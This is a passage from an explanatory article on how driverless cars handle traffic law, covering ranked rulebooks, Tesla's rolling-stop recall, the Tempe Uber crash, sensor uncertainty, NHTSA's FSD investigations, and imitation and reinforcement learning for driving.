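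Censi and colleagues think engineers shouldn't set the most important priorities alone. They want national or global regulations to set those concerning safety and liability, after an informed public debate, and each manufacturer to set the rest. Part of their mathematics supports this division, because they prove that a manufacturer can rank rules the regulator left unranked, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference the regulator has set. The proof doesn't cover a new law that must rank above existing rules, so someone has to recheck how the car chooses after such a change.

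Writing and ranking the rules by hand takes considerable work. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and its researchers estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs to check for conflicts. The researchers proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, and twelve groups form only 66 pairs. They considered the order of the groups open to discussion, except that human safety comes first.

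They also suggest that cars could learn thresholds such as the minimum clearance from local driving data. They argue that this can't compromise safety, because the safety rules would still have the highest priority. That seems too confident. The collision rule protects people only as well as the car predicts their movements, and the clearance is partly meant to protect them when a prediction is wrong. A car that learned its clearance in a city where drivers pass very close to cyclists would have less room for prediction errors, even if the collision rule still ranked first.

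### Monitors, validators and penalty points

A car that crosses the line under an exception hasn't broken the rule, but under a rulebook that ranks the rules, it has broken one rule to follow a more important one. The difference matters to the police because a maker's ranking doesn't change the law, and somebody may still have to decide whether the reason for crossing was good enough.

In Sartor and Wyner's simulation, a validator decides whether a violation is mitigated or punishable. A monitor can report what the car did but not why, so the car supplies its type, what it perceived around it and the steps of its reasoning. Sartor and colleagues quote a penalty of £100 and three points for failing to comply with a traffic sign.

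The validator evaluates each action regardless of the car's earlier violations. Those violations only lower the car's own points (the tokens in the code) and its risk level, which fall together. For example, a violation with a penalty of 3 takes a car from 12 points and a risk level of 0.6 to 9 points and 0.45. The formula never restores points, so the car can commit only four violations of this size in its lifetime.

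The printed code differs from this description because the two lines that read the risk level and use it to decide whether to attempt a violation are switched off. Sartor and Wyner explain that only the simulator needs these lines, but a later formula still uses the old risk level. If run as printed, the code would deduct the points and then stop with an error, because Prolog can't calculate with a variable that has no value.

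The timing of the deduction also differs. The paper describes losing points for each confirmed violation, but the code deducts them when the car decides to break the rule. The car therefore loses points even if no camera sees the violation, and even if the validator later accepts its reason. Deducting points for unseen violations has some merit, but deducting them when the car had a good reason defeats the purpose of the validator.

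The bigger problem is that the unfinished run-time exception accepts any stated justification, including being late. It also bypasses the points, because the code deducts them only when a car breaks a duty, and a car with an exception has no duty to stop. A car that is running late could therefore go through every stop sign without losing points. The validator might not flag this, because it uses the same rules as the car and receives the same justification.

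The law is much more selective about which reasons justify breaking a rule. Driving on a footpath is an offence in the UK, but section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes an exception if the driver proves to the court that they did it to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. Dutch law has a general principle that people may break a criminal rule if this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. Prakken thinks this principle would cover slight speeding, or driving safely through a red light, to get an injured person to hospital in time. A better run-time exception would need at least a list of acceptable interests and a test of whether the car could protect them without breaking the rule.

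Penalty points may also work poorly on cars that share software. Points discourage a human driver from repeating an offence, but one car's points have no effect on the other cars in its fleet. If each of 3,000 cars starts with 12 points, the fleet can commit 12,000 three-point violations before every car has run out of points. If the cars all make the same mistake at the same kind of junction, it makes more sense to penalise the company and have it correct the software.

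### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released a written exception to the duty to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes the "rolling stop" function in Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that required a human to supervise it. The function let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph, provided that it met all of these conditions:

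1. The function was switched on in the car's settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The car came to a complete stop only if one of the conditions failed. Engineers had chosen this behaviour, stated it precisely and fixed it before release, so it met every requirement of the build-time argument. It was still a bad rule, because continuing without a complete stop was illegal in most US states, according to Motor Authority.

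The function was available for about 15 months. Tesla met NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, twice in January 2022 and then agreed to recall 53,822 cars. It carried out the recall by switching the function off in a software update. The reason given in the recall report was that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries involving the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

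The absence of known crashes is only weak evidence for Musk's view without the number of rolling stops or a comparison with full stops. The conditions also depended on the car detecting everyone nearby. A full stop gives the car more time to detect a cyclist it missed on the approach, and the cyclist more time to react.

Sartor and Wyner's simulated cars are similarly allowed to skip a stop when they detect no other road user. Tesla's conditions were stricter, since they also covered visibility and the speed limits of the surrounding roads. A car that is allowed to break a rule whenever it detects no danger is therefore likely to face the same objection on real roads.

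Tesla's explicit conditions for rolling stops made the problem easier to deal with. The regulator could read what the function did, and Tesla could disable it without changing the rest of the driving system. If a learned system had picked up rolling stops from human examples, engineers would have had to find out when it made them before retraining it or adding a check.

### Whether driverless cars should ever break the law

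The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law and recommends reforms, asked the public whether automated vehicles should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. It received 178 responses from car makers, police forces, charities, individuals and others. Reed and colleagues examined the published responses and found no consensus on either question.

Opponents of any speeding argued that speed limits reflect the physics of crashes, and that a tolerance would soon become the new limit. They considered existing tolerances a leftover from the days of inaccurate speedometers and said driverless cars don't need them. They also said a car should abandon a manoeuvre that requires speeding, or never start it.

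Those in favour mostly wanted narrow exceptions. A car might speed briefly to finish overtaking before it meets oncoming traffic, or slow down gradually after entering a lower limit so that it doesn't surprise the driver behind. Some would also let it match the speed of surrounding traffic. None wanted cars to go much faster than the limit, or to speed because a passenger asked. Some suggested allowing speeding for at most 5 or 10 seconds. Driving at 66 mph instead of 60 for ten seconds saves only one second, so such a time limit would let a car complete a manoeuvre but would barely shorten the journey.

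Respondents' views on whether a driverless car should mount the pavement depended on the reason. A majority would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. About a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it because of the danger to pedestrians, such as children and blind people, who may not be able to get out of the way. The Highway Code advises drivers to avoid mounting the kerb for an emergency vehicle, so some respondents would allow driverless cars to do something that it discourages human drivers from doing.

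The best argument for strict obedience is that an exception in the software applies to every car in the fleet whenever the car judges that the conditions for it are met, even if the car is wrong. A person who rolls through a stop sign affects only one junction. Driverless cars also record their speed and position, so their makers can't count on breaches going unnoticed. Reed and colleagues ask whether prosecutors should then bring charges for every small breach, which they don't do with human drivers.

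Strict obedience can also cause problems. A car that won't cross a solid line to pass a stopped van can block the street until the van moves, and may break a law against impeding traffic. A car that won't edge past a red light to let an ambulance through can delay it. Prakken concludes that traffic law should guide a car's behaviour without completely governing it, because social conventions and common sense sometimes override the law.

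Germany chose a middle way in its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which requires a car to obey traffic rules by itself. If the car could continue only by breaking one, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition, suggest a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor" and send the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve it. Remote assistants do similar work for some American services, but German law makes a person responsible for the decision.

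The German arrangement works well for the double-parked van because the car has time to wait for an answer. It also spares the maker from deciding in advance how many minutes of delay justify crossing a line. It doesn't help when a car has half a second to swerve across the line to avoid a child, but people accept violations most readily in such cases. Violations that only save time are the hardest to justify, and for those the car can usually stop and ask.

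### Crash dilemmas and careful driving

Public discussion has often focused on a much rarer choice. In a 2016 study, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to consider dilemmas such as whether a car should kill a pedestrian or drive into a wall and kill its passenger. Censi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such dilemmas were "something to solve in a split second" for a driverless car, and tested a milder version.

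Researchers fed false data to the planner of a research car, showing two vehicles that had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and its braking was limited to 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 m to stop and couldn't avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

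The second ranking reduces the maker's liability but can increase harm. Because a rulebook's ranking is strict, the car would choose a violent crash that was somebody else's fault over a slight bump that was its own fault. Germany's law instead requires the accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not choose between them based on personal characteristics such as age.

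Prakken argues that researchers should pay less attention to these dilemmas and more to avoiding them. He found that they hardly ever occur in Dutch case law. The closest case involved a driver who swerved to avoid a deer at night and hit another car. The Dutch Supreme Court held that nobody could expect the driver to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself. Most of the law concerns what a driver should have anticipated. The owner of a motor vehicle that hits a pedestrian or cyclist is liable unless the accident was practically unavoidable, and courts almost never accept that excuse if the victim was under 14. Courts expect drivers to allow for children running out and cyclists failing to give way.

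A car can avoid some dilemmas by anticipating hazards and slowing down. Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars 12 m ahead, and the car responds after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². At 20 mph, it stops in about 9.5 m, before reaching the child. At 30 mph, it would need about 18 m, so it hits the child at roughly 22 mph unless it swerves, perhaps into somebody else.

In 2021, Julian De Freitas and colleagues, including two of the rulebook researchers, Andrea Censi and Emilio Frazzoli, made a similar case for replacing driverless dilemmas with practical tests of common sense. According to Reed and colleagues, De Freitas's group wanted driving to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. Reed and colleagues agree with much of this, but still want governments to define good behaviour first.

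Makers can't ignore crash dilemmas completely, because any ranking of collisions implies an answer to them, even if nobody has thought about it. They can check those answers in simulation before release. But a car drives past parked cars many times a day and may never have to choose between two victims, so its speed beside parked cars probably matters far more. Careful driving can also conflict with keeping traffic moving, since a car that did 20 mph past every parked car on a busy main road could cause a queue behind it, as Google's did.

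## When the rules are right but the sensors are wrong

Slowing down beside parked cars helps a child only if the driverless car detects the child stepping out. The two papers that express parts of the Highway Code as logic set this problem aside. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor and colleagues assume the sensor readings entering the rule base are correct, and they don't use image recognition or any other machine learning to produce them. Sartor and Wyner also trust the output of learned perception, and they assume the car can condense it into plain statements, such as "there is a vehicle oncoming from the right".

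Separating the legal logic from perception is sensible in a research project, because people can study the logic without building a perception system. But the logic can't correct false information from the sensors. If a car misses a stop sign or a snow-covered line, it drives through the junction because the rules, correctly applied to the facts it has, allow it to.

Investigators could also miss the mistake. The validator in Sartor and Wyner's framework relies on the car's record of the scene, which would contain no stop sign, so it might find nothing wrong. An investigator would also need the original camera images to check whether the record was accurate.

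### What "sees stop sign" hides

In the coded Rule 171, the fact `sees(ego, 'stop sign')` is either present or absent, but an object detector outputs a probability, such as "stop sign, 0.87", and a box around the object. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, describe two common detector designs. One-stage detectors typically divide an image into a grid and estimate, for each cell, the probability that it contains a certain kind of object, along with the coordinates of the box. Two-stage detectors pick out promising regions before classifying them, which is more accurate but slower.

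Engineers turn that score into a fact by choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a sign that scores 0.87 never reaches the rule base. At 0.5 it does, but so might a red advertisement, and the car could brake for it on a main road with a lorry close behind. A lower threshold means fewer missed signs but more phantom ones. The best setting depends on what the car will do with the fact. Easing off for a phantom sign 80 m ahead does little harm, so a low threshold is fine for that, but hard braking needs a higher one.

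The car also has more than one chance to detect a sign. At 30 mph, a camera that takes ten images a second captures about 30 of them over the last 40 m before the line. Tracking software links the detections in successive images into one object, and engineers might require a sign to appear in three images out of five before the car accepts it. That filters out brief errors but can delay recognition of the sign by half a second. Thirty images also provide far fewer than thirty independent chances, because a branch that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

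A map can supply a sign's information when the camera misses the sign. However, the map may still show a sign that workers removed last week, or lack one they put up this morning, so engineers have to decide what the car does when the map and the camera disagree.

Missed detections are more dangerous in rules that depend on something being absent, because Prolog treats "no pedestrian detected" as "no pedestrian". With Tesla's rolling stops or Sartor and Wyner's exceptions for empty roads, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian is allowed to do something risky. A safer rule would require a positive fact such as `crossing_seen_clear`, which perception would supply only if the sensors could see the whole crossing. If a parked van blocked the view, the fact would be missing and the car would have to stop.

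### A wrong speed in a correct formula

Measurements can be wrong too. With both cars travelling at 20 m/s, the following-distance formula gave a minimum gap of 43.2 m. Suppose the front car is really doing 18 m/s, but the rear car measures its speed as 20 m/s. The front car can stop in 20.25 m instead of 25 m, so the rear car needs a gap of about 47.9 m but keeps only 43.2 m. If the front car then brakes as hard as the formula allows for, and the rear car brakes only as hard as the formula requires, the rear car hits it at about 14 mph.

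An error in distance has a smaller effect than an error in speed. Overestimating the gap by 1 m leaves the car 1 m short of the safe distance, while overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s leaves it about 2.4 m short at 20 m/s and 3.7 m short at 30 m/s. Underestimating the front car's speed only makes the rear car leave a longer gap than it needs. Engineers can therefore use the low end of the estimate. If the measured speed is 20 m/s, give or take 2, they put 18 into the formula and accept the longer gap. This works only if the margin of error is still right in fog or glare.

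### The Tempe crash

The NTSB has published an unusually detailed account of a perception failure. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise. It had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system reported no sensor failures. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her:

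| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
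| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It also based its predictions on how each kind of object typically moves. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary.

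The software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB explains that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In effect, Uber's engineers had assumed that people would follow the rule about where to cross. Herzberg was crossing illegally, but the central reservation beside the crash site had brick paving that looked like a path. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

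The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held back its brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the design allowed maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision completely, which was no longer possible. The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

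The car had enough time to stop. It was about 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in roughly 42 m within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off whenever its own system was driving. In the simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

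The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A driverless car has no operator to intervene, so its perception and prediction have to be good enough on their own.

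### Hazards without a broken part

The Uber crash did not require anything in the car to break. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for their situation, as well as foreseeable misuse. Its subject is called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and the full standard came out in 2022.

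Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a system's limitation into a hazard. Low sun shining into a camera or a person pushing a bicycle can be a triggering condition. Engineers then sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazards, they change the design or restrict where the car drives, and they use testing and analysis to search for unknown ones.

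Nobody can show that this search is complete. A company therefore also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and justify that decision, because the standard doesn't set one figure for every system.

### Redundancy and shared failures

The obvious remedy for a missed stop sign is another source of information. Suppose, for illustration, that each car in a fleet of 3,000 meets 50 stop signs a day, and that the camera system misses 1 in 1,000. That makes 150 misses in 150,000 encounters a day. If the cars also use a map that lacks 1 in 100 of the signs, and the gaps in the map are unrelated to the camera's misses, both sources will miss the same sign only 1.5 times a day on average.

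But some failures have a common cause. At roadworks, a temporary stop sign may not be on the map yet, and a digger may hide it from the camera. If a tenth of the camera's 150 daily misses have a cause that also makes the map miss the sign, both miss those 15 signs. The map catches 99% of the other 135, leaving 1.35. Together they miss about 16 signs a day, more than ten times as many as if the failures were independent.

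Improving the map so that it lacks only 1 sign in 1,000 would barely help, because the 15 shared failures would remain. Engineers would do better to find out what those 15 have in common, but this is difficult. They can measure each source's error rate separately, but they can find shared failures only by testing both sources on the same rare scenes. Two cameras can share a failure if they feed the same trained model, and so can two models trained on the same images. A checker that relies on the driving system's own perception will also miss any object that system fails to detect.

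The calculation also assumes that the car stops if either source reports a sign, so the phantom signs from both sources add up. A few needless stops may be tolerable, but needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash. Requiring both sources to agree before the car brakes reduces false alarms, but the car then misses more real hazards.

Backup systems can also interfere with each other. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that they considered Volvo's emergency braking incompatible with Uber's software. The radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's system available.

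### Slower driving when the car is unsure

A detection score is more useful if it is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the objects scored at 0.9 are really there. Engineers can calibrate a detector on recorded examples, but its scores may become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. Wörmann and colleagues describe a study by Hasan and colleagues that tested pedestrian detectors on image collections they had not learned from. The specialised detectors did worse than general-purpose object detectors trained on larger and more varied collections, which probably contained more poses and more partly hidden people.

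Detectors have improved since that survey, but companies still face the same problem when they enter a new city. Developers can simulate scenes that recordings rarely contain, such as near-collisions, though the simulated images may not closely resemble real ones.

A driverless car therefore needs monitors that detect when its input is degraded or unlike anything in its training data. For example, a monitor could detect that a camera image has lost contrast, or that the camera no longer picks up lane markings shown on the map. The car then has to respond, and the simplest response is usually to slow down.

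Article 19 of the Dutch traffic regulations already requires drivers always to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Prakken includes it among the rules that require a car to judge what it can observe. Engineers can turn this rule into a maximum speed. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², a car that can reliably detect obstacles up to 40 m away may drive at no more than 16 m/s, or about 36 mph. If fog halves its detection range to 20 m, the maximum falls to about 24 mph.

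The coded Rule 171 relies on perception working. Article 19 adjusts the car's speed to how well perception works, which makes it a good model for other rules. The range has to be the distance at which the car can detect the hardest relevant object, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes, not a lorry covered in reflectors. If the monitor fails to detect the fog, the car will keep driving as if it could detect everything within 40 m.

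### Cameras alone or with lidar and radar

Waymo argues that its 200 million driverless miles show that cameras alone aren't enough for safe driverless services at scale. Radar's ability to work in fog is one good physical reason to agree. But Waymo drove those miles with cameras, radar and lidar, so they don't show how its cars would have performed with cameras alone.

Tesla instead began moving to a camera-only system in mid-2021. It developed a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) in October 2024 and identified nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal.

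NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises serious doubts about the monitor. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until just before the collision. Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began updating the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla itself concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

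Tesla has said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released this feature or which cars had it. Even if it fully solves the glare problem, it may not help much in thick fog, where little usable light from a distant car may reach the camera.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). This is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The title sounds damaging, but outsiders can't tell from it what radar did better or whether later camera systems matched it.

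In the same letter, NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures their relative speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These figures will be useful if Tesla can supply them, because engineers need the detection range to apply a rule like Article 19 and the speed accuracy to decide how much to add to the following distance. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of its answers, so the agency had not yet reached a conclusion.

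These findings are evidence that Tesla's monitor is unreliable in poor visibility, but they don't settle whether a camera-only driverless car could be safe. FSD still relies on a human supervisor, and NHTSA lists nine crashes without giving a crash rate for driving in fog or glare, or a comparison with cars that have lidar and radar. The true number may be higher, because NHTSA believes limitations Tesla described in its data could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office published a letter making a related point about Tesla's own safety statistics, that a car may send Tesla no data after a crash severe enough to destroy its communications.

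Extra sensors don't guarantee safety either. In Tempe, radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed, but the software treated the lidar detection that followed as a new object with no history. Still, adding radar or lidar seems more justified in a driverless car than in driver assistance, because nobody is there to take over when the cameras fail. A camera-only car could instead slow down or stop whenever it couldn't see well enough. To do that, it would need a very reliable way to detect poor visibility, and NHTSA is investigating that part of Tesla's system.

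In a separate inquiry, NHTSA is examining whether FSD accurately detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings and responds to them appropriately (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

### Police officers and dark traffic lights

Some facts are hard to establish even with excellent sensors, because they depend on how a scene is interpreted. For example, Dutch drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty. Prakken notes that people find such terms clear, but a driverless car has to recognise the behaviour they describe.

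To respond to a police officer's gesture, the car has to work out whether the person is an officer, whether the gesture is meant for this car, and whether it means stop or go. If the car mistakes somebody waving to a friend for an officer waving it through, it may run a red light. It would be sensible for the car to immediately obey a possible signal to stop, but to wait for better evidence or a remote assistant's confirmation before obeying a possible signal to go. The car usually has a few seconds to interpret a gesture, so the vision-language model that Waymo considers too slow to control the car could help.

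Drivers in California must treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, while under the Highway Code, British drivers should treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care. An ordinary car that had only the permission rules printed in Sartor and colleagues' paper would wait indefinitely.

In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had a rule to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes sent requests to a remote assistant for confirmation. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that some had to wait for an answer. Waymo temporarily suspended its service and said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

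When a single car detects a dark traffic light, it is reasonable for it to send a request to a remote assistant, because glare may have hidden a lit lamp from the camera or a lorry may be blocking the view. But a power cut makes many cars send requests at the same time. If 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per answer, they can deal with 140 requests a minute. If 300 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 160 a minute. A company that plans its staffing on the assumption that requests are independent will have too few assistants when many requests share a cause.

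The shared cause could also have helped the cars interpret the dark lights. If 40 cars report dark lights at different junctions within a few minutes, a power cut is a much better explanation than 40 separate camera errors. A system that combined those reports could make the rest of the fleet treat dark lights in that area as out of order, without waiting for an assistant to confirm each one.

### Rules that use probabilities

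A threshold discards information about uncertainty before the rule base can use it. Probabilistic logic keeps that information. ProbLog, a language based on Prolog, lets a programmer attach a probability to each fact:

`0.95::sees(ego, 'stop sign').`

`0.80::sees(ego, 'solid white line across the road').`

If the car detects the stop sign with probability 0.95 and the line with probability 0.80, a threshold of 0.9 passes only the sign to ordinary Prolog, and the coded Rule 171 produces no duty to stop. If the car is certainly at the junction and the two detections are independent, ProbLog calculates a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 that the car must stop.

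The car still has to use that probability to decide whether to stop. Suppose its makers assign a penalty of 100 to driving through a stop sign and 1 to stopping needlessly. Going has an expected penalty of 0.76 × 100 = 76, while stopping has an expected penalty of 0.24 × 1 = 0.24, so the car should stop. With these penalties, it should stop whenever the probability that it is required to is above about 1%. That may cause too many needless stops on a busy road, where each one increases the risk of a rear-end collision, so the makers might have to raise the penalty for them.

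This is better than ignoring a faint white line, but it depends on calibrated scores. The detections may not be independent, since snow can hide both the sign and the line. A programmer can represent the snow as a shared cause, but has to think of it first and estimate how often it affects detection. Exact calculations can become slow as the number of uncertain facts grows, which is a problem for a car that must respond in a fraction of a second. ProbLog can also only use the possibilities it receives from the perception system. If that system outputs "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" but never "pedestrian", a rule about pedestrians won't apply, even if the software calculates the probabilities correctly.

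## Learning to drive from data instead of written rules

A driving model trained on data can work without labels such as "pedestrian", because training links sensor input directly to the car's movements. The model still has to learn traffic norms. Engineers mainly teach them through imitation, in which the model copies recorded human driving, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises in simulation to raise a score.

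### Copying recorded drivers

For imitation, engineers store what a car sensed at each recorded moment and where its human driver went over the next few seconds. The model receives only the sensor data and proposes its own path, for example as six points half a second apart. Training then adjusts the model's weights to bring the two paths closer together. A common measure of the distance between them, called the loss, is:

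`loss = average over all recorded moments of Σ ‖p_k − h_k‖²`

Here `p_k` is the model's k-th point and `h_k` is the human's. If the human stopped at the line and the model's last two points lie 1 m and 2 m too far forward, that moment adds 1 + 4 = 5 to the sum. Training changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over a very large number of moments.

The formula contains no traffic law, so the model learns to stop at stop signs only if the recorded drivers stopped. Suppose eight out of ten drivers crossed the line at 5 mph and two stopped completely. A model that minimises squared error in speed will cross at the average speed, 4 mph, every time. Similarly, if half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. Newer models, such as the Diffusion Planner that *FlowDrive* (2025) uses for comparison, avoid averaging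 by generating one plausible path at a time. At the stop sign, such a model would roll through about eight times out of ten, as the recorded drivers did.

Engineers can remove illegal driving from the recordings, but they have to define it before they can find it. A rolling stop is easy to define by the car's speed at the stop line, but a failure to yield is much harder to define.

Small errors also build up. During training, the model always starts from where the human driver was, but on the road it starts from wherever its own last decision put the car. At 30 mph, a car steered half a degree off course drifts sideways by about 12 cm a second, or 1.2 m in ten seconds. Few recordings show a driver that far out of position, so the model has few examples of how to steer back, and its next decision is likely to be worse.

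A driving model makes far more bad decisions if it can't recover from its mistakes. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second for ten seconds, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake each time. If it recovers from every mistake at once, it makes an average of 0.1 bad decisions. If a mistake instead puts it in an unfamiliar position where all its later decisions are bad too, the average is about 5. For an error rate of ε over T decisions, the average is `ε·T` with immediate recovery and about `ε·T²/2` without recovery.

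Engineers can reduce the problem by adding artificial disturbances to the recordings, so that the model also practises recovering. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) notes that imitation needs such disturbances to work robustly, and lists shortcuts that learned planners pick up, such as repeating the driver's previous action. A car that is braking usually continues to brake for the next half second, so a model can achieve a low loss without learning why people brake.

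In one of Look's comparisons, on the nuScenes collection of recorded drives, the end-to-end model UniAD had an average distance error of 0.66 m. A very simple model had an error of only 0.35 m by taking a shortcut: it used the car's own motion and no information about the road. That model would be unfit to drive, so closeness to a human path is a poor measure of driving. Researchers call this kind of test open-loop because the model's choices don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

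### Practising for a score

Reinforcement learning doesn't need human recordings. The model drives in a simulator, a formula called the reward scores each step, and training makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely. Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, used a reward that fits on one line:

`reward per step = speed / top speed − w₁·b₁ − w₂·b₂ − w₃·b₃`

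Each `b` is 1 while the car is breaking a rule and 0 otherwise, and each `w` is that rule's weight. The rules require cars to slow to 10 near junctions (the top speed is 50), keep a stopping distance from the car ahead, and use the right-hand lane when it is free. The reward has no separate penalty for crashing, but a crashed car stands still and earns nothing for a while.

The University of Trieste researchers trained drivers with all three weights at 0 and again with all three at 1. In each case, 40 cars shared one model on a small network of 12 one-way road sections and nine junctions, and the researchers repeated the training 20 times. Cars trained without the rules drove faster and crashed more. When the researchers varied the traffic from 10 to 80 cars, their crashes kept rising as cars were added. Cars trained with the rules crashed far less, but the roads became congested, and beyond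 a certain point adding cars no longer increased the total distance travelled.

A rule's weight determines whether the car earns more by obeying it. Leaving aside crashes and the other two rules, a car at top speed near a junction earns `1 − w₁` per step, while a car at the permitted speed of 10 earns 0.2. If `w₁` is 1, the speeding car earns nothing, so slowing down is better. If `w₁` is 0.5, the speeding car earns 0.5, so speeding is better even though the reward includes the junction rule.

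The reward may also contain a mistake. The distance rule should compare the gap ahead with the car's stopping distance, which is `v²/(2a)` for speed v and braking a, but the printed formula has `2·a·v²`. Cars in the simulation can see 50 units ahead, and an empty road is treated as having a car at that distance. Even on an empty road, a car would therefore break the printed rule at any speed above about 3.3, while the correct formula would allow speeds up to about 13. A faulty reward, like a Prolog rule with a missing condition, runs without an error message. If the software used the printed version, it penalized almost all normal driving, which could explain some of the lost speed and some of the extra safety.

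### Driving among copies of itself

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Apple that used reinforcement learning to train a driving model. In self-play, one model controls every road user in the simulation, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the model does. The team used a system called Gigaflow to run 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. The eight maps had a total of 136 km of lanes, and the software randomly stretched and flipped them for variety.

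The model drove 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's price of less than $5 per million km, the whole run would cost under $8,000. The model trained without examples of human driving. Its reward favored reaching goals, making progress and staying in lane, and penalized collisions, leaving the road, harsh movements, reversing and running red lights.

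The researchers gave each simulated driver different weights, which the model received as input. Some drivers were therefore cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The researchers also had up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. After training, an engineer can choose the car's driving style by setting the weights, without retraining. For example, lowering the weight for red lights makes the car more willing to run them.

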